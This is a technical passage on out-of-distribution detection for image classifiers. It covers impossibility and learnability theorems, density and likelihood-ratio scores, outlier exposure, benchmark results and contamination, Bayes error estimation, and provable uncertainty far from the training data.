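The proof starts with a P_in that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a P_out that always produces the number 2. Let $\lambda$ be the algorithm's worst expected error over all situations, and let $y$ be any number between 0 and 1. In a slightly changed situation, P_in has a tiny gap around $y$, with the lost probability moved to the number 3, and P_out always produces $y$. The supports are still disjoint, but if the gap is narrow enough, the training sample almost never reveals it, so the algorithm treats $y$ as it did before.

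If the algorithm accepts $y$ with probability $q$, its error after the change is at least about $\pi q$, so $q$ can't exceed $\lambda/\pi$. Since this is true for every $y$, the algorithm accepts on average at most a fraction $\lambda/\pi$ of familiar inputs before the change, and its error then is at least $(1-\pi)(1-\lambda/\pi)$. That error can't exceed $\lambda$ either, and rearranging gives $\lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi)$.

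If half of all inputs are outliers, the bound is 25%. If 1% are outliers, the bound is 0.99%, so no algorithm can guarantee a noticeable improvement on the 1% error from accepting every input. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because the set of perfect rules in this construction has a VC dimension of only 1.

Outliers that hide in an invisible gap are contrived, but a limited training set causes similar trouble without them. Take 150,000 different images and choose 100,000 of them at random. Let P_in produce the chosen images equally often, and let P_out do the same with the other 50,000. An algorithm that receives 50,000 training samples has then never seen at least 100,000 of the images, and it has no way of telling which of those are outliers. If it flags them all, it raises a false alarm on at least half of the familiar inputs. If it accepts them all, it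 misses every outlier. No mixture of the two does better, so its expected error is at least

$$\min\left\{\pi,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi)\right\}.$$

When outliers make up a third of inputs or fewer, this minimum is $\pi$, the error of a system with no detector. Garov and Chaudhuri call the general version a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies whenever, for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, the possible situations include every way of dividing the set between P_in and P_out and every way of distributing probability within each support.

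This theorem also limits the practical value of a positive result from Fang and colleagues. They show that, for standard networks and disjoint supports, some network size makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. That is far more than the 150,000 the theorem requires, so 50,000 training samples still give no guarantee.

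### Assumptions that make learning possible

When the designer knows that every outlier lies further than some distance $\tau$ from the support of P_in, Garov and Chaudhuri use a detector that accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training sample. The miss rate is exactly zero because no outlier is that close to a training sample. False alarms happen only when a familiar input has no training sample within $\tau$.

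To count the samples needed, suppose that the inputs have $d$ coordinates and that no two familiar inputs are further apart than $R$. We can cover the support of P_in with at most $M = (2R\sqrt{d}/\tau)^d$ small cubes whose diagonal is $\tau$. A familiar input can only cause a false alarm if its cube contains no training sample. All the cubes with a probability below $\varepsilon/M$ together hold less than $\varepsilon$, so we can ignore them. Any other cube stays empty with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n/M}$. Hence

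$$n = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

samples are enough to keep the false alarm rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$.

With $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, this is about 155,000 samples in two dimensions and about $10^{21}$ in ten. Fewer are enough if the data lie close to a surface with few dimensions, as natural images may. We also can't confirm $\tau$ from familiar samples, which is a more basic difficulty. If the real gap is smaller than $\tau$, the detector may miss every outlier.

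If $R$ is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough. For any $n$, P_in might consist of $2n$ small clusters scattered among $n$ clusters of outliers, which recreates the problem with the 150,000 images. Detection is still "non-uniformly" learnable, meaning that the algorithm stops after a finite number of samples and then meets its error target with probability at least $1-\delta$. But that number depends on P_in and can't be bounded in advance.

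One of Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithms first draws $(2/\varepsilon)\ln(2/\delta)$ samples, or 148 for $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, to find a ball that probably holds nearly all of P_in. It then uses the ball's size to calculate how many more samples it needs, so the user learns the total only after collection has begun. In ten dimensions, doubling the ball's radius multiplies the number of cubes by about 1,000.

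The supports of P_in and P_out can touch if one of the densities is smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri require this density to satisfy $|p(x)-p(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^\gamma$ for constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Such a density has to fall gradually to zero before it reaches the other support, so few of its inputs lie near the border. If P_in is smooth, the detector estimates its density and accepts the regions where the estimate is high. If P_out is smooth, the detector accepts small regions around the training samples. This is one of the few positive results that cover near outliers, but the user has to know $C$ and $\gamma$.

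Another option is to assume that P_in has a convex support, meaning one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The detector can then accept everything inside the convex hull of the training samples, the smallest convex set that contains them, without ever accepting an outlier. For single numbers, the hull is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest, and a new familiar input falls outside it with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. In two dimensions, the hull can leave out nearly all familiar inputs. This happens if nearly all of P_in's probability lies on the edge of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sample points.

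Convexity is also implausible for raw images, because an even blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph would have to count as in-distribution.

| What the designer knows | Is some fixed number of samples always enough? | Is detection non-uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ separates them | Yes with a known limit on the spread of P_in, otherwise no | Yes |
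| They are disjoint and one density has a known smoothness | Yes with a known limit on the spread of P_in, otherwise no | Yes |
| They are disjoint and P_in has a convex support (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and P_in has a density | No, even with a limit on its spread | Yes |

Fang and colleagues study two further assumptions. One is that the designer has a finite list of possible in-distributions and can identify the right one from the training data. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each P_in on the list, $H$ contains a single rule that comes close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every P_out that may accompany that P_in. The result therefore assumes that such a rule exists, which is most of what a user would want to prove.

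The other assumption requires a measure of volume, with a finite total, under which an equal mixture of P_in and P_out has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere. It also requires that $H$ contains a perfect rule and isn't too complex. Among the rules that accept every training sample, the detector can then choose the one that accepts the smallest volume. The perfect rule is one of the candidates, so the chosen rule can't wrongly accept more volume than it wrongly flags. By the density bounds, its miss rate is therefore at most $b^2$ times its false alarm rate. The false alarm rate approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the miss rate does too.

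For images, the guarantee depends on how we measure volume. If every combination of pixel values counts equally, nearly all the volume is static, which no source of photographs produces, and no finite $b$ works. A measure concentrated on natural images would be much better, but nobody can write one down.

Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether near-outlier detection is feasible. They list CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a standard benchmark for this task, and note that some near-outlier pairs may overlap and so fall under the impossibility theorems.

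### Flagging inputs of low density

Many detectors estimate $p_{in}(x)$ and flag inputs where it is low. By the likelihood-ratio rule, this is optimal when the outliers are uniform noise. There is also a worst-case argument for it. If we know only that the density of P_out never exceeds some $b$, the miss rate is at most $b$ times the volume the detector accepts. The best region to accept is then the smallest one that holds, say, 95% of P_in, which is where $p_{in}$ is highest.

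Both arguments depend on how we measure volume, which depends on the coordinates we use to describe the input. Suppose a familiar input is a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Flagging the 5% of inputs with the lowest density means flagging values below 0.22. If we store the cube $z = x^3$ instead, the density of $z$ is $2/(3x)$, which is lowest for bright inputs, so the same rule flags values of $x$ above 0.97. If we store $x^2$, the density is the same everywhere, so the rule cannot rank one input below another.

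The three descriptions contain exactly the same information, and image files commonly store brightness raised to a power. In 2021, Le Lan and Dinh objected to density-based detection because a change of coordinates can change which points have high density. The likelihood ratio is unaffected, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

In 2019 Nalisnick and co-authors reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly gave images of house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues' density model showed the same error.

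This can happen even if the model's densities are perfect. Suppose a familiar input consists of 1,000 independent draws from N(0,1), and an outlier consists of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The density of P_in depends only on the sum of the squared values and decreases as this sum grows. The sum is around 1,000 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 45, and around 250 for outliers. Practically every outlier therefore has a higher density than every familiar input, and the AUROC is close to zero. The likelihood ratio still separates the two groups almost perfectly, because they hardly overlap.

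Researchers disagree about whether this explains the failures on real images. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider it implausible that the outliers people care about lie where the true density of P_in is high, and argue instead that small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failures, even when the distributions don't overlap. A more accurate model would help if Zhang and colleagues are right, but not if the example with 1,000 draws is closer to the truth.

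A common remedy is to estimate the density of a classifier's internal features rather than of the pixels. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve, with the same shape for every class but a different centre $\mu_j$. Their score is

$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_j)\right),$$

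where $x$ now stands for the features and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the common shape. Under this assumption, and with equally common classes, the score equals the logarithm of the true density plus a constant. Softmax confidence behaves quite differently. With two classes centred at −2 and 2, it approaches 100% as $x$ moves far beyond either centre, where familiar inputs hardly ever occur.

Morteza and Li prove that their score matches an "ideal" detector, which they define as a threshold on $p_{in}$. They therefore show how well the score tracks the density, but do not prove that outliers have low density.

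Their experiments suggest that the exact match matters little. With a false alarm rate of 5% and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, the score missed 57.0% of outliers on average over six outlier sets. The energy score, computed from the classifier's ordinary logits, missed 73.6%. But an older score based only on the distance to the nearest class centre also missed 57.0%, although it is suboptimal according to their analysis. This older score is nearly the same as the first whenever one class dominates the sum. On CIFAR-10, the energy score did better than both, missing 33.0% of outliers compared with about 37% for the other two.

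### What training on outliers estimates

A network trained to separate familiar inputs from training outliers ranks inputs by $p_{in}(x)/p_{train\text{-}out}(x)$, which uses the distribution of the training outliers in place of the unknown out-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that two other methods are trained toward the same ranking. One adds a background class for outliers to the classifier, and the other trains the energy score to differ between familiar inputs and training outliers.

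A likelihood ratio built for the wrong outliers can detect outliers much less well than density alone. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and training outliers follow N(3,1). With a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio rule flags numbers above 1.645 and catches 91% of the training outliers. If the real outliers follow N(−3,1) instead, it catches about two in a million, because it scores lower numbers as more familiar. At the same false alarm rate, a low-density rule flags numbers more than 1.96 from zero and catches 85% of the outliers in either case.

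Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar pattern on images. They trained CIFAR-10 detectors using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the out-distribution. The table gives the share of outliers that each detector missed at a 5% false alarm rate, where random flagging would miss 95%.

| Detector | OpenImages (source of the training outliers) | House numbers (SVHN) | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 |
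|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no training outliers | 63.7% | 47.9% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| Separate network that tells CIFAR-10 from OpenImages | 0.0% | 6.2% | 65.8% | 83.8% |
| The same task, in a network shared with the classifier | 0.04% | 4.7% | 53.9% | 77.5% |
| Shared network, score multiplied by the top class probability | 0.6% | 8.6% | 42.8% | 58.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 42.3% | 54.1% |

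The separate network detected new OpenImages photographs almost perfectly and caught most house numbers. But it missed far more CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers did. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it missed 96.5% of the outliers, slightly more than random flagging would. This is probably because the two CIFAR datasets resemble each other in style more than either resembles OpenImages, so a network can separate the training sources without learning which objects are in-distribution.

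Multiplying the score by the classifier's top class probability adds information that doesn't come from the training outliers. In the shared network, this reduced the misses on CIFAR-100 from 77.5% to 58.8%, though results were slightly worse on OpenImages and house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product when the real outliers are unknown. They also recommend a training out-distribution that covers the whole input space. Where neither training source produces any inputs, the ratio is undefined, and the training objective doesn't determine the network's output.

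A more recent method replaces the likelihood ratio with an estimate of total variation. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, use the formula

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \sup_{|T|\le 1/2}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_p[T] - \mathbb{E}_q[T]\big)$$

and train a network to play the part of $T$. In their method, $p$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, with an extra label for training outliers, and $q$ pairs inputs with labels at random. The score of an input is its contribution to the estimate. If there is only one familiar class and half of the inputs are outliers, the quantity they estimate is exactly half the TV between P_in and the training out-distribution. With more classes, it also reflects how well the inputs predict their class. It doesn't measure the distance from P_in to the outliers that the detector will meet in use.

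With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and a false alarm rate of 5%, the total variation method missed 24.9% of outliers on one network, compared with 47.6% for the best rival trained on outliers. Much of this gap came from additional training outliers, which Ma and colleagues made by cutting images into blocks and rearranging them. The rival missed 32.5% when it also used these scrambled images, and the total variation method missed 44.5% without them.

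The new objective seems to help somewhat. In another comparison, on a different network, it missed 41.6% of outliers, while an ordinary classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from outliers missed 57.6%. But the outliers in these tests were house numbers, textures, and photographs of scenes and places. Ma and colleagues report no result for CIFAR-10 images, on which Bitterwolf and colleagues' separate network did no better than chance.

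## How close do present detectors come to the limit?

A detector may miss many outliers because the two distributions overlap or because the detector is weak, and the AUROC looks the same in both cases. On the standard image benchmarks, most of the evidence suggests that the detectors are weak, although nobody can rule out some overlap.

### Results on near and far outliers

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of about 88% against near outliers and 91% against far ones. On ImageNet the figures were about 76% and 85%. ASH, a later method that removes weak activations inside the network before computing the score, raised the ImageNet AUROC to about 96% for far outliers but only to about 78% for near ones. Part of this gap between near and far results arises because *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted its ImageNet outlier sets into near and far by how poorly existing detectors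 did on them.

On CIFAR-10, where labels depend on image content, a similar dataset can be easier to detect than a dissimilar one. Stoica and colleagues computed a score from 25 noisy copies of each image, which makes a detector harder to attack but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Without an attack, its AUROC was 84.1% against CIFAR-100 and 78.8% against house numbers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested softmax confidence on fourteen ImageNet networks. The near outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from a larger version of ImageNet in classes that don't overlap with the usual 1,000. The table shows the share of outliers that five of the networks missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

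| Network | ImageNet-OOD (near) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a small convolutional network | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, a larger one | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ViT-S/16, a small transformer | 79.7% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, a large convolutional network | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Using the largest logit as the score instead of the confidence reduced the last network's miss rates to 44.8% and 34.4%. Overlap can hardly explain why the detector still misses a third of texture photographs, since close-ups of fabric and bark rarely look like ImageNet's objects.

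### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

If overlap caused most of the errors, changing how the network was trained would make little difference. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) in effect tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* by combining each of 21 detectors with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The outliers came from eight sets, ranging from images similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

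Every network was tested on the same familiar images and outliers, so the TV between them did not change. The AUROC, averaged over detectors and outlier sets, still varied widely. It was 89.7% for a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each photograph, and 74.3% for one trained with a newer recipe called TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 network was the better classifier, with an accuracy of 80.9% compared with 77.6%. Its low AUROC must come from the network and the detectors rather than the images.

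Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better, as earlier work had suggested, but only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%. Above that, detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of only −0.08. They attribute the decline to aggressive regularisation, such as training on blends of two photographs, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits.

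The category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Without the near outliers, the share due to the match rose to 33%, because all the detectors had done poorly on near outliers. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied a lot between networks. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers, came second and was much steadier.

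If anything, these results overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable settings on a validation set that included outliers, which users normally lack.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Classifier training doesn't require the features to keep information that is irrelevant to separating the training classes. For example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it photographs of dogs and scored each one by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from its features to the nearest class centre, measured relative to the spread of the training data's features. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

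The photographs themselves overlap much less than that, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs quite well. This network wasn't trained to do so, and no score computed from its final features can recover information those features lack. A feature extractor preserves all of the TV only if its features still determine which of the two densities is larger at each input, and three-class training doesn't reward that.

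Li and colleagues measured the loss on larger networks by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of a particular outlier set. They call it the Oracle because, unlike an ordinary detector, it is trained on real outliers. Even the Oracle made substantial errors on held-out ImageNet-OOD photographs. Li and colleagues describe the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

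The Oracle's error is an upper estimate of what the features have lost, so "irreducible" is too strong. The Oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that the features do contain. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 for familiar inputs and 3 for outliers. No linear score has an AUROC above 50%, but the feature's absolute value has an AUROC of about 80%. Earlier layers may also hold information that the final features lack, which could be one reason why GRAM does well.

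A detector can also fail when the features are good enough to separate the distributions. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent features that follow N(0,1), and outliers differ only in the first one, whose mean is 3 instead of 0. The distance from the centre has an AUROC of 97% when measured along the first feature alone, but only about 56% when measured over all 1,000, because random variation in the other 999 obscures the difference.

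Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the features of familiar images and outliers vary, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. But they needed the outliers to choose the directions, and the best choice for one set of outliers did not work for others. On one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wildlife photographs worse.

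Confidence-based scores have a different weakness, because a classifier can have low confidence in a familiar image. The networks were much less confident about the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of its classes. Separating these from ImageNet-OOD photographs by confidence gave an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were often highly confident about photographs of striped textures, and every logit-based score did about as badly as guessing on them.

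They report a similar result for language. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed about 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, at a 5% false alarm rate, which is what random flagging would achieve. However, SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its sentence pairs is correct under the definition that Zhang and colleagues use.

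### Why scale, ensembles and extra outliers did not close the gap

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, and detection improves, though only slowly on near outliers. With the largest network in the table, the Oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 95%, and the best of six ordinary scores was clearly lower. Irrelevant features again caused much of the gap between the two.

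An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. They should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can be used as an outlier score. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about which network is right, and that this uncertainty shrinks with more training data even though outliers are no less common. They fitted a final layer to classify fixed features as airplanes, dogs or trucks, and tracked the uncertainty about its weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single set of weights.

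This supports the objection for a final layer, where enough data will determine the weights. It is weaker evidence about whole networks. Even unlimited samples from P_in don't constrain a flexible network's outputs on inputs that P_in never produces, so separately trained networks could still give different outputs on outliers. Whether they do depends on how training generalises, which the experiment didn't test.

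Outlier exposure had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using small photographs from 597 other classes as the out-distribution. Detection improved on most outlier sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes, such as noisy or blurred ones, and on photographs of those classes from other collections. This may be a serious drawback for a user who needs the classifier to work with a dirty lens.

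Adding an explicit "other" class worked only for outliers similar to those in training. A network with the classes keyboard and porcupine, trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", also classified bottles and cans as "other". It failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Modelling the familiar data more accurately didn't improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, then replaced the measured shape step by step with a sphere to make the fit worse. The fit worsened at every step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

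### Why a detector might answer the wrong question anyway

Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors test whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, when they should test whether it comes from a different distribution. They want new methods that at least try to estimate the probability that it does. But that probability depends on P_out, so a detector trained only on familiar data has to use a substitute for it. Some substitutes are much better than others, so it is useful to compare them.

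Softmax confidence also helps identify the classifier's own mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separated correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones with an average AUROC of 84.8%. GRAM scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. If a person checks the flagged images, flagging an ambiguous but familiar photograph that the classifier would have got wrong is still useful.

The drawback is that softmax confidence is worse at separating outliers from difficult familiar images. Its AUROC against outliers was 90.7% when the familiar images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified, while GRAM's was 89.7% in both cases. So this defence of softmax confidence works for users who want to catch any unreliable prediction. It doesn't help with a striped texture that the classifier confidently labels as an object, and it isn't evidence that present detectors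 are near the limit.

### Datasets that look alike can be far apart

A network trained on samples from both distributions can separate sources that a person would struggle to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained a network to identify which of three large, varied web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

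This accuracy puts a lower bound on the distances between the collections. If each source supplies a third of the images, no rule can be right more often than the one that picks the source with the highest density. Writing $A$ for the accuracy and $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the densities, we have

$$3A \le \int \max(p_1, p_2, p_3)\,dx \le 1 + \mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2) + \mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_3).$$

With $A = 0.847$, the two distances on the right add up to at least 1.54. Neither can exceed 1, so each is at least 0.54. Since any of the three collections can be taken as $p_1$, this holds for every pair, and the average over the three pairs is at least 0.77, apart from sampling error. A better network could only raise these bounds.

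The separate network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages implies an even higher total variation distance (TV), at least about 0.95. Overlap between the two distributions can therefore explain almost none of softmax confidence's misses on OpenImages photographs.

Both networks needed labelled samples from each source. The user of a detector lacks these, so the networks' accuracy is not a fair target for a detector that has seen only P_in. Measuring accuracy on held-out images also matters, because a large network can memorise the source of each training image. It would then perfectly separate the training images from two random halves of the same collection without having learned any real difference.

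A large TV also doesn't show that a detector could find the differences a user cares about, because TV includes every difference, even those in image compression, cropping and the collector's taste in pictures. Suppose a wildlife camera photographs a species absent from its classifier's training data, with the same lens, in the same light and against the same trees as the familiar photographs. The cues that separate one web collection from another are missing, so the TV may be much smaller than a comparison of benchmarks suggests.

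### Outliers that are not outliers

Some of the errors counted against detectors come from mistakes in the benchmarks. In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein inspected the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that many images, more than half in some sets, showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. They assembled a replacement called NINCO and checked each image to confirm it contained no such object. NINCO is one of the two near sets that Krumpl and colleagues used.

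Contamination creates a false ceiling. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed outliers are really draws from P_in, and a perfect detector separates all the genuine ones. It still can't rank the mislabelled images below other familiar images more often than chance, so its measured AUROC is

$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac12 = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

If half of the outlier test set is actually familiar images, a perfect detector scores 75% and appears to catch only 52.5% of the outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. Good detectors would all level off near 75% on such a set, and someone comparing them might conclude that the distributions overlap. In a sense they do, because mixing in familiar images multiplies TV by $1-c$, but this overlap comes from the test set and no user would meet it in practice.

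This calculation simplifies real contamination. An ImageNet object in the corner of a street scene isn't a typical draw from P_in, and a detector may flag the image because of its unusual composition. The detector then scores a correct rejection, though it arguably should have accepted the image. Contamination can therefore favour detectors that respond to style over those that recognise objects.

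Leaks in the other direction, of outliers into the training data, make results look too good. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and some popular networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on the usual 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for these networks, while accuracy hardly changed. Their pretraining included the outliers, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a class that was new to them.

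### Estimating the Bayes error

To find out how close a detector is to the limit, we need the Bayes error, which is $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$ when familiar inputs and outliers are equally common. The most direct method is to train the best classifier we can on samples from both distributions and measure its error $e$ on held-out inputs. No classifier can have an error below the Bayes error, so the Bayes error is at most $e$ and TV is at least $1-2e$, apart from sampling error. An error of 10% shows that TV is at least 0.8, but TV could be as high as 1, since a better classifier might make no errors.

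A bound from the other side needs a rule whose performance we know relative to the optimum. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited training data, its error $e_{NN}$ is at most $2e^*(1-e^*)$, where $e^*$ is the Bayes error. Solving for the Bayes error gives

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2e_{NN}}}{2} \le e^* \le e_{NN}.$$

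If the nearest-neighbour error settles at 20% as the training set grows, the Bayes error lies between 11.3% and 20%. With real photographs, however, the nearest training example is usually a very different picture, so the measured error can be far above the value it would reach with unlimited data. The lower bound calculated from it is then too high, which is another way to underestimate the best achievable accuracy.

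We could also estimate the Bayes error from a classifier's probabilities. For each input, the best possible rule errs with the probability of the less likely source, so the Bayes error is the average of this smaller probability over all inputs. The method works if the probabilities are correct. An overconfident network that assigns 99% to its answer on every input would give an estimate of 1%, whatever the true error. Zhang and Sun's smoothed densities for CIFAR-10 can make the estimate too high instead, because smoothing can add overlap that the real distributions don't have.

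No method can remove this difficulty without an assumption about the distributions. For example, two sources might draw from a pool of a trillion different images. In one world, each source draws uniformly from the whole pool, so TV is 0. In another, the pool is split at random into two halves and each source draws uniformly from its own half, so TV is 1. If we collect 50,000 images from each source, the chance that any image appears twice is about half a percent in either world. Without a repeat, we can't tell from the samples which world we are in. A trained classifier would be wrong on about half of new images in both worlds, even though the Bayes error is zero in the second.

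Real photographs aren't split at random, and we can rule out that possibility by assuming that similar images have similar densities. But then any claim that a detector has reached the limit depends on how similar we assume the densities are and how we measure similarity between images.

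## Can a classifier be made provably unsure far from its training data?

Inputs extremely far from anything P_in produces don't overlap with in-distribution data, so a classifier with $K$ classes should give each class a probability of about $1/K$ on them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks tends to 100% instead. Later work changed the classifier so that its confidence provably tends to $1/K$, or at least stays below 100%.

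### Why ReLU networks become certain

A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so every logit has the form $f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it, and it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between two logits is

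$$f_1(\alpha x) - f_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2).$$

Unless $(v_1-v_2)\cdot x$ is exactly zero, this difference grows without limit. Suppose there are two classes and the difference is $0.2\alpha - 1$.

| α | Difference between the logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 50 | 9 | 99.99% |

With more classes, the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray eventually gets nearly all the probability. Dividing the logits by a constant (temperature scaling), a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays this. If the constant is 1,000, the confidence still reaches 99.995% at α = 50,000.

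The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in any region. Some ReLU networks break this condition. For a single number $x$ and $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, the function $r(x+1) - 2r(x) + r(x-1)$ is a bump that equals zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. A network whose logits are all such bumps is maximally unsure far away. But Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine normal training producing such a network, and they consider how to enforce this during training a completely open question.

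Radial basis function networks have the desired property by construction. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training inputs $x_l$, so all logits shrink to zero far away. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)},$$

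where $A$ measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.64.

### Certified Certain Uncertainty

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, kept the ReLU network and added two density models. They fitted $\hat p_{in}$ to the training images and $\hat p_{out}$ to 80 Million Tiny Images, their training out-distribution. If an outlier is equally likely to carry any label, the probability of label $y$ is

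$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y\mid x,in)\,\hat p_{in}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p_{out}(x)}{\hat p_{in}(x)+\lambda\,\hat p_{out}(x)}.$$

Here $\hat p(y\mid x,in)$ is the network's ordinary softmax output and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, set to 1. The method is called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It never changes which class is most probable, because the out-distribution term adds the same amount to every class.

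An ideally trained outlier-exposure network gives the same confidence as this formula. But the network has to learn the balance between P_in and P_out, and nothing controls what it learns far from both training sources. CCU instead computes the balance from densities whose behaviour is known everywhere.

Each density is a mixture of 100 multidimensional bell curves. During training, Meinke and Hein keep every curve in $\hat p_{out}$ at least twice as wide as the widest curve in $\hat p_{in}$, so that $\hat p_{in}(x)/\hat p_{out}(x)$ shrinks toward zero as $x$ moves far from the training data. For example, if the input is a single number, $\hat p_{in}$ is N(0,1), and $\hat p_{out}$ has the same centre but a standard deviation of 2, then $\hat p_{in}(x)/\hat p_{out}(x) = 2e^{-3x^2/8}$. The table shows the confidence for ten classes when the network itself is 100% certain.

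| Distance from the centre | Density ratio | Confidence after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 0.068 | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 10.0% |

The narrower curve eventually falls faster, so the ratio tends to zero in every direction and the confidence tends to $1/K$, however certain the network is. If the widths were reversed, the ratio would grow and the network's overconfidence would return. The guarantee therefore comes from the constraint on the widths and would hold even if both densities fitted the data badly.

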